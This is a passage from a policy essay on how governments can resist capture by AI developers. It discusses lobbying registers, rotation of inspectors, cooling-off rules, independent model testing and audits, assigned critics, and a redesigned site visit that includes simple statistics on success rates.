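The European Union had a similar problem of balance when it drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, model developers had their own workshops, which about 350 other organisations, including rights groups, academics and smaller companies, could not attend. The organisers had promised to share the minutes, but the group's sources said participants never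 received them. Developers have good reason not to discuss unreleased models in public, but if competing developers attended the same workshops, commercial secrecy was a weak reason for keeping academics out.

A rule that officials never attend alone can reduce the influence of status and relationships on their judgement. Kwak cites an experiment in which pairs of players behaved more aggressively when members of their own group were watching and more deferentially when outsiders were. An official who visits a developer's offices alone is watched only by the developer's staff. Bringing a colleague means someone from her own side is watching too, and provides a second set of notes.

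That experiment was very different from a government meeting, and the closest practical example is incomplete. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Congress that it wanted at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, partly to protect their objectivity, but lacked the money to put two at all of them. A two-person rule would be expensive for a small AI testing body too, and it would not cover phone calls or chats at conferences. Two people from the same team may also defer to the same host. A second official from another department, such as one that deals with employment, would be more likely to ask different questions.

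### What the EU and UK registers show

Since January 2025, every manager at the European Commission, down to heads of unit, has had to publish meetings with lobbyists within two weeks. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) requires the date, place, subject and organisation, plus minutes recording the main points, the positions taken and any conclusions. Managers may meet only organisations on the EU's lobbying register. The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency* estimates that about 1,500 officials now have to publish their meetings, up from about 400.

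The change made much more contact visible. Transparency International's EU office counted 5,813 meetings in the first four months of the new Commission, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous one. *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) reported that at least 492 of them concerned digital policy, including the AI Act. Only 16 per cent of all meetings were with civil society groups. The count includes each meeting once for every organisation present, so there were fewer separate meetings than the total suggests.

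The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the register to study large technology companies in the first half of 2025. They found 146 meetings between the companies and the Commission, and 232 with members of the European Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reported that companies lobbied on AI more than any other topic.

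MLex's report of this analysis gives three meetings a day, a figure that appears to include the Parliament, while *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) gives more than one a day for the Commission alone. Both figures are consistent with the totals over about 125 working days.

The EU rules leave out some of the contact that matters most for AI. They exempt private and social meetings, as well as meetings where an organisation supplies facts, data or expertise at the Commission's specific request. If an official asks a developer to explain a new model, the public may never learn of the briefing. Staff below head of unit, who often do the drafting, don't have to publish their meetings. The Commission also withholds the names of the lobbyists, so a reader can't tell whether an official met a chief executive or a junior employee.

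Managers can also comply with the rules while revealing very little. The Good Lobby's *Meeting minutes charade* (2025) describes an investigation by the news outlet Follow the Money into published minutes of meetings, such as one between Commission Vice-President Teresa Ribera and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. Some summaries mentioned only "current affairs" or were just 25 words long. Officials kept fuller, confidential minutes, which the Commission released only on request and with heavy redactions.

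Britain publishes less, and more slowly. DSIT (2026) gives each meeting one line in its list of ministers' meetings for October to December 2025. The entry for a meeting on 21 October between Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reads "To discuss AI infrastructure". The department last updated the file on 24 March 2026, five months after the meeting. The FCC's deadline of two business days gives opponents a far better chance to reply before officials decide.

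Journalists have still learned a lot from the British lists. Stacey and Milmo (2025), in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*, found that Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, met people from or close to the tech sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70 per cent more often than the Conservative minister before him. In the first quarter of 2025, Kyle met executives or representatives of seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, 15 times, according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025). DSIT officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more often than they met any other company, and talked to Anthropic about using AI agents in public services.

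These figures show who had access and roughly what they discussed. Ministers can answer that they also meet other people. Democracy for Sale counted 90 ministerial meetings with five technology companies in six months, but it also quoted a minister who called the charge that the government listened only to big technology companies "as unfair as it is unfounded". The register can't settle that argument, because its one-line entries leave out what the companies asked for.

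Some contact never appears in the register. Hiru News' *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* reports that the Guardian needed four freedom of information requests over 12 months to find out about meetings between Varun Chandra, an adviser to Keir Starmer as prime minister, and six large US technology companies. It also reports that the Cabinet Office refused to list his other outside meetings and called the request "vexatious". When someone asked Ofcom about its dealings with generative AI companies, it replied that people in several teams could hold the records (Ofcom's *Communications with Gen AI companies*). An agency with no central list of its contacts will struggle to notice if it hears mostly from one side.

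### Why disclosure does little about sincere belief

Disclosure works best against influence that people would be ashamed of. An official who takes a sponsor's money and then votes for the sponsor's bill has reason to fear publicity, but one who has sincerely come to share the industry's view has nothing to hide and may be proud of the meetings. Kyle openly defended his, saying "That's how you deliver value for the public," according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*. He may have been right, but publishing the number of meetings couldn't show whether he was.

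Kwak adds that sincere belief is harder to change than self-interest. An official who favours a company for money would switch sides for a better offer, but one who has adopted the company's outlook, partly because of its prestige, may not know where the belief came from, so neither a rival's offer nor a good argument is likely to change her mind.

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence. One thought that making lobbyists disclose their meetings with policymakers might be slightly effective, but not very. Another disagreed, citing US laws on registering lobbyists and foreign agents as effective and strictly enforced. Many interviewees thought that no targeted rule could do much about cultural capture. These were opinions, but the FCC's record supports the doubts about transparency, since decades of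 public logs did not make access equal.

A register is still worth having, because nobody can check other safeguards, such as staff rotation and balanced meetings, without a record of who met whom. Minutes would be more useful if they listed the specific claims a developer made, such as that a model can't carry out a certain kind of attack, so that other experts could dispute them.

### Rotating people in regular contact

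Rotation ends relationships before they grow too strong. The NRC has had resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978 and has changed the limit on how long they can stay five times. The table draws on *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the agency's executive director, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), which records the latest change. Government auditors found in 1983 that an inspector took one to two years to get to know a plant. The last column assumes this takes 18 months and shows how much of a full tour would remain.

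| From | Longest tour | Main reason for the limit | Share of tour left after learning the plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 1980 | 3 years | Fear that inspectors would lose objectivity | 50% |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving costs made inspectors hard to recruit and keep | 70% |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Auditors warned that forced moves would drive out experienced staff | Varies |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant | 70% |
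| 1997 | 7 years | Savings of $1.75 million on relocation | 79% |
| 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty in filling posts | 85% |

The longer limits gave inspectors more useful time at a plant, but each extension added less than the one before. The move from seven years to ten adds only about six percentage points, so it mainly helps recruitment. Hanson (2025) gave recruitment as his reason for supporting it in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, because inspectors have to live near the plants and the old limit forced them to move house.

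The evidence that rotation keeps inspectors objective is weak. Callan said the five-year limit helped, but gave no measure of objectivity. The limit may not have affected many people. In November 1997 the more junior resident inspectors had been at their plants for 1.4 years on average. Had they all been serving full five-year tours, the average would have been about 2.5 years, so many were evidently leaving early. That year 22 per cent of resident inspectors left the programme, twice the share in 1994.

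The latest change won't produce better evidence, because Safford's memorandum directs staff to assess the effect on recruitment and retention and does not mention objectivity. The agency had also just given up its strict seven-year limit on tours. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had criticised it for setting that limit in one manual while allowing exceptions in another, which could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC made the manuals consistent by keeping the exceptions.

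The NRC also has rules that limit inspectors' ties to plant staff without making inspectors move. It discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with plant staff (NRC, 2022). A June 2026 manual also requires them to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity" (NRC, 2026), though a week away is a small interruption. In 2025 the agency missed its target for giving inspectors this kind of varied experience, which it blamed on a government shutdown.

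The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, moves the leader of each supervisory team to a different bank every three to five years and generally chooses someone who isn't from the bank's home country. *State of play regarding the nationality of Joint Supervisory Team coordinators* (Nouy, 2017), a letter from the chair of the ECB's supervisory board, called rotation "a sound practice which helps to avoid supervisory capture". The letter gave no evidence for this, and the ECB had been supervising banks for less than three years when it was written.

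The ECB's design limits the knowledge lost through rotation. National supervisors supply part of each team, including deputies to the leader, according to the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams*. The five-year rotation plan in Nouy's letter applied only to the ECB's own staff, so national staff who knew a bank well could stay when the leader left.

An AI testing body could rotate its evaluators at less cost than the NRC rotates its inspectors. Most of the leading American developers are around San Francisco, so an evaluator could move from one to another without moving house. If she took six months to learn a developer's systems, a two-year posting would leave her 18 months to use that knowledge. NRC inspectors typically overlap with their successors for about three months, and she could do the same.

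Rotation would do little about an outlook that all the developers share. Kwak describes US offshore oil inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, almost all of whom had worked for oil companies on the platforms they inspected. One agency employee described the oil workers as people the inspectors had "been friends with all their life". Moving those inspectors between platforms would have changed very little, and the same may be true of rotating a former lab researcher among companies full of her old colleagues.

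### Cooling-off periods and recusal

A cooling-off period bars a former official from lobbying her old agency for a set time after she leaves government. It mainly reduces the reward she can expect from industry, because a company that wants access has less reason to hire her. Kwak suggests that longer bans could also make officials identify less with industry. The best evidence is a study of state insurance commissioners, cited by Emery and Faccio, which linked such limits to stricter oversight. But a commissioner runs insurance oversight for a whole state, so the result may not hold for a junior evaluator.

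A cooling-off period would do more to protect rival developers' secrets than to stop friendships from influencing officials. AI capabilities change so fast that an evaluator who waited 18 months before joining a developer would know little that was still current about its rivals' unreleased models, but she would probably still be friends with her former colleagues. A ban on lobbying alone would also not stop her from advising the company's lobbyists, as long as she didn't contact her old agency herself.

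Cooling-off periods can also apply to people joining the government. A testing body could hire people who recently worked for a developer but keep them away from that developer's models for a year or two. Banning such hires altogether would deprive it of the people who best know how to test. The cooling-off rule works less well in AI than in banking because there are so few leading developers that a former OpenAI researcher who assesses Anthropic is judging a close competitor of her old company.

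Staff on loan need tighter separation, because they expect to return to the lender. At a minimum, a permanent official should take every decision about the lender and its competitors, and the secondee should not see those competitors' confidential files. The department should also publish the secondee's duties, which DSIT would not do for the employee it borrowed from Faculty. Separation is harder in general policy, since a decision on whether to require audits affects every developer. Secondees are therefore safest in work such as building tools or teaching staff, where the department gains skills without letting the lender shape its rules.

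These rules need people who can enforce them. Experts told Wei and colleagues that US conflict-of-interest reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices often don't know what jobs at AI companies involve. Even an experienced regulator has lapses. An earlier report by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) lists investigations into employees who held prohibited securities and senior managers who failed to give advance notice of meetings with outside parties.

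### What strict rules cost

The NRC's staffing problems are a warning for AI testing bodies. In 2025 seven of its resident offices fell below 90 per cent of full staff, and that was an improvement on previous years. AI testing bodies compete with companies that pay much more, so every restriction on shares, friendships or future jobs will put off some good candidates. Higher pay would offset part of this, but a government that can't afford it might do better to restrict what recruits work on than where they can work afterwards.

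Strict disclosure could also make companies less forthcoming. Ofcom withheld the briefings for its chief executive's meetings in the United States, arguing in *Official engagements in California* that releasing them would probably harm its ability to deal with companies there. Any regulator could use that argument to avoid scrutiny, but it has some force in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before they told the public. They might have hesitated if officials had to publish a summary within two weeks.

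The EU's exemption for expertise that officials ask for protects some conversations of this kind, but it also keeps routine briefings off the register. A better rule would require agencies to publish the date and the names of the organisations promptly for every meeting, and to delay only the details that could help an attacker. Someone outside the agency should review each delay, so that officials can't extend it to avoid embarrassment. A developer's request for quick approval of a model would then appear within days, while an account of how the model had got round its safeguards could wait until the company had fixed them.

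## Safeguards on evidence: independent tests, second opinions and assigned critics

Governments can also give officials separate test results or a critic to consult, without changing their contact with developers. Officials can then attend the same briefings with less risk of being misled. These measures deter fewer recruits than limits on shareholdings or future jobs, but they require money, expertise and usually the developer's cooperation.

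### What public testers can test, and who lets them

By May 2026 CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which uses the center's old name and announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adds that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is valuable because an ordinary model refuses many dangerous requests, and refusals show only that the safeguards held that day, not what the model could do for someone who got round them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

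OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so every major US developer was now taking part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Participation is voluntary, as it is in Britain. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but notes that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model.

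If a developer refuses to share a model before release, AISI can still test it once it is on sale, as any customer could. But that is too late for a warning before release, and the institute won't have a version without safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that British MPs were worried in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some models for testing before release, although companies had agreed to this at the Bletchley Park summit the year before.

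In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model. On 12 October The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had changed its mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is short but long enough for a developer to release a model.

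In October the British government sought a legal right to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, through a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report from November, lists the lack of such powers among ten gaps in British AI policy. It also notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, so Britain could struggle to enforce an order against one of them. Britain's best leverage would probably be the company's wish to sell there.

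Even guaranteed access wouldn't ensure that a company acts on a bad result. The committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator, and that nothing obliges a company to act "when public and company safety assessments differ". An AISI report can still inform a minister, who would otherwise have only the company's assessment.

### Independence from industry and from politicians

A testing body that takes no industry money may still be unable to report its findings freely. CAISI takes no fees from developers, yet its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, the request came after the government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and after his replacement had resigned within a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports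 on how safely AI systems performed.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, said that three senior CAISI officials would also move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help run the center.

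Critics told the Associated Press that the center might change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. This could happen without industry lobbying, because an administration that wants American models to beat Chinese ones has its own reasons to dislike a damaging test result.

Being close to power can also have advantages, however. Others told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. In Britain, AISI sits inside a ministry, and the prime minister has taken up its concerns. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", alongside Andy Burnham's warning to a parliamentary committee.

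Whether a government publishes its test results is the best sign of whether close contact with companies has turned into control by them. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results, so an official who wanted to protect a carmaker would have to suppress data that the public expects to see. Some details of AI tests have to stay secret, but the US government has withheld much more than that. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. In November the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Legislators can't judge how demanding a test was without seeing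 it.

AISI has made its tools easier to check by publishing Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. If two bodies run the same test and get different results, they can look for the reason.

### Audits that developers must undergo

In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that goes further than any other state's, requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The audits will come late for a technology that changes every few months, but state officials will then have an auditor's account of each company as well as the company's own.

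The reliability of an auditor's account depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone re-measure a sample of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

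The danger of an AI model is much harder to measure than soot, and a judgement is harder to check than a chimney reading. But the Gujarat auditors' problem was their incentive to please the client, not a lack of skill, and AI auditors hired by developers will have the same incentive. A government could cheaply copy the system of paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random, as long as there are enough qualified auditors to make random assignment meaningful.

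### Opponents in the room

At a hearing on 13 October 2026, British MPs made AI developers answer their critics. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees first explained why they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In a private meeting with the companies, an MP would have had to rely on her own objections.

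The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed making such opposition a permanent part of regulation. In a 1991 article on what they called tripartism, they argued that regulators and firms learn to cooperate through repeated dealings and the use of discretion, but that the same conditions encourage capture. Tripartism keeps those relationships and adds a public-interest group that has access to all the regulator's information, sits in on negotiations with the firm and can go to court if the regulator won't.

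American workplace safety law has included part of this idea since 1970, when it gave workers' representatives the right to accompany government inspectors. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that unionised factories, where someone is more likely to use the right, had more frequent and thorough inspections and paid higher penalties for violations. Inspectors evidently did more when somebody was watching on the workers' behalf, though unionised factories may differ in other ways, and tougher enforcement does not necessarily mean fewer injuries.

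No group represents the public on AI as naturally as a union represents its members. Safety nonprofits, civil liberties groups and creative workers want different things, so a government that picks one of them also partly chooses which objections it will hear. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting groups compete for the role, so that a rival can replace one that has grown too friendly with the firm. This does not solve the security problem of showing unreleased models to more people.

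A government can instead employ someone to argue against companies. In Florida, a state lawyer called the Public Counsel represents customers when utilities ask to change their prices. Stephen Littlechild, formerly Britain's electricity regulator, studied the office's settlements with utilities between 1976 and 2002 and found that they accounted for most of the value of price cuts, although most reviews ended in other ways. The Public Counsel knows that its clients usually want lower bills, but a public advocate on AI would have to decide whether the public wanted faster access to new models or longer testing. Her critics would say that she had gained undue influence over the process herself.

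The law professors Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz suggested a kind of critic who does not need a client. Their 2011 article "Regulatory Contrarians" describes someone attached to an agency who has enough standing to get a hearing and enough independence to criticise, but who cannot make the agency's decisions. The US tax service has a similar critic, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who reports to Congress without letting the service review the text first. Nina Olson, who held the post for 18 years, repeatedly criticised a scheme that paid private firms to collect tax debts. The service dropped the scheme in 2009, but Congress brought it back in 2015.

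Carmen Segarra played a similar part at the New York Fed without that protection, and her managers dismissed her. A contrarian in an AI testing body would need a fixed term, a budget that the director can't cut and a right to publish. The critic would also need to see the test results, because without them they could offer little data and few technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who particularly valued comments that contained both.

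### Experts outside the agency

Officials can discount what an assigned critic says because she is supposed to find fault, whereas a scientific reviewer is supposed to reach whatever conclusion the evidence supports. Tran and colleagues describe this as the difference between issue advocates, who narrow the choice to the policy they favour, and honest brokers, who widen it. Officials need both critics and reviewers, because a reviewer who sets out several reasonable readings of a test may not press any of them very hard.

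The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks panels of outside scientists to vote on new drugs. Audrey Zhang and her colleagues found that the agency went against about a fifth of the votes between 2008 and 2015, usually because it was stricter than the panel. But in its most notorious recent disagreement, the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, in June 2021, although no panel member had voted the previous November that the evidence for it was good enough. Three panel members resigned, and congressional investigators later criticised how closely the agency's staff had worked with the company. The panel did not prevent the approval, but because its vote was public, far more people knew there was something to investigate.

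In AI, the panel of cryptographers that assessed Anthropic's lattice results was able to do similar work within days because Anthropic had published the papers. Outside reviewers of an unreleased model would first need access to it, and many qualified reviewers have worked for a developer or taken money from one.

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its committees their own experts on technical questions. In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, which concluded that President Reagan's planned missile shield had little prospect of protecting the population. The Pentagon demanded that the paper be withdrawn, but the office refused. In 1995 a new Republican majority, looking for savings, stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year. Congress now gets some technology assessments from GAO, its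 audit office. The Office of Technology Assessment's small budget was easy to cut, and any new office for AI would face the same risk as soon as it annoyed a majority in Congress.

### Heard and dismissed

Officials can hear an excellent critic and still not change course. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned the Federal Reserve's conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that bankers' pay rewarded them for taking risks that would seldom go wrong but would be disastrous when they did. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called his premise slightly Luddite, and much of the room agreed with Summers.

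Rajan's listeners did nothing improper. They had a reasonable-sounding reply, and nobody required them to test it. A critic can supply a missing argument but can't make anyone weigh it. If the Fed had had to write down which of his claims it rejected and what evidence would change its mind, its staff could have gone back to the list in 2006, when house prices stopped rising. Wei and colleagues recommend independent review of rules, advisory boards and public advocates for AI, but for the effects of identity, status and relationships they propose no specific remedy and only call for more research.

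One experiment suggests a way to make people do so. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff (1997) gave pairs of students the same papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident in Texas. One student represented the injured rider and the other the driver, and they tried to agree a settlement. Each also guessed privately what a judge would award. On average, the rider's side guessed about $22,000 more than the driver's side, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle.

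Other pairs read a short explanation of this bias and then listed the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between their guesses fell below $5,000, too small to distinguish from zero, and only 4 per cent failed to settle. In related experiments, it did not help to tell participants about the bias without asking for a list, or to ask them to write an essay arguing the other side's case.

If this carries over to officials, a training course that warns them about capture will do little by itself, and asking them to imagine what a campaigner would say will not help much either. It may work better to have each official write down what is wrong with her current view. The parallel is imperfect, because the students knew which side they were on, while an official believes that she is neutral. After a persuasive visit, though, she can apply the exercise to whatever she now feels inclined to tell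 the minister.

### A one-day visit, redesigned

Suppose a ministry wants to know how reliably a developer's unreleased agent can repair faults in large programs. On an ordinary visit, officials would get a tour, a talk, lunch and a demonstration of one impressive repair. The ministry instead sends the official who will advise the minister, an engineer from the public testing body and someone from the employment department. The engineer prepares 40 tasks and tells the developer only what kind they are and what software they need.

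| Time | What happens | What it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.00 | Each official privately writes down her estimates | Forgetting what she thought before |
| 9.30 | The engineer draws 20 of the 40 tasks by lot, and the developer starts them all | Rehearsed tasks |
| 10.00 | Developer's staff explain the model and answer questions the officials sent in advance | Letting the host set the agenda |
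| 1.00 | Everyone sees the results and full records of all 20 attempts | Hand-picked successes |
| 2.30 | Officials write new estimates, then a critic who has read the same records speaks | Hearing one side |
| 4.00 | Officials write final estimates and list the weaknesses in their own conclusions | Defending a first impression |

The agent completes 11 of the 20 tasks, or 55 per cent. With 20 separate tasks the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 11 percentage points:

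√(0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.11

The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts, so its true success rate on tasks like these probably lies between a third and three-quarters. The engineer could instead have made the 20 attempts by running four tasks five times each. If the agent had then managed 5, 5, 1 and 0 successes, the total would still be 11, but the standard error would be more than 20 points, because a fifth attempt at the same task adds little information about other tasks. Repeated attempts are more useful when the ministry fears misuse, because a single success matters there.

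The estimates should include something the visit gives no evidence about. Suppose the adviser wrote in the morning that the agent would complete 75 per cent of such tasks, and that the company had a 60 per cent chance of publishing its safety results on time. By the afternoon she has changed these estimates to 55 and 80 per cent. The agent's results justify the first change. Nothing she saw bears on the second, so she should suspect that she made it because she has come to like her hosts.

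The ministry can score the estimates later. If public testers find that the agent completes 50 per cent of such tasks, the adviser's squared error will have fallen from (0.75 − 0.50)² = 0.0625 to (0.55 − 0.50)² = 0.0025. One official's scores from one visit prove little, but after a few dozen visits the ministry would know whether visits improve its officials' judgement. It would also know whether the critics do, because everyone writes estimates before and after hearing them. After the visit, the adviser should also have to answer the critic's main objections in writing, which nobody asked Rajan's audience to do.

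This takes several weeks of an engineer's time, so a ministry would keep it for visits that come before a real decision. The critic would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and some developers would refuse an outsider even then. Someone from the testing body who had no part in arranging the visit could do the job instead, though she may share the developers' outlook more than an outsider would.

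A developer may also refuse to run tasks it hasn't seen, perhaps for a good reason such as the cost of setting up the software. The officials can still visit, but they should record what they asked for and the reason the company gave. They learn more from a refused request than from a test nobody mentioned, because they know exactly what they have not seen.
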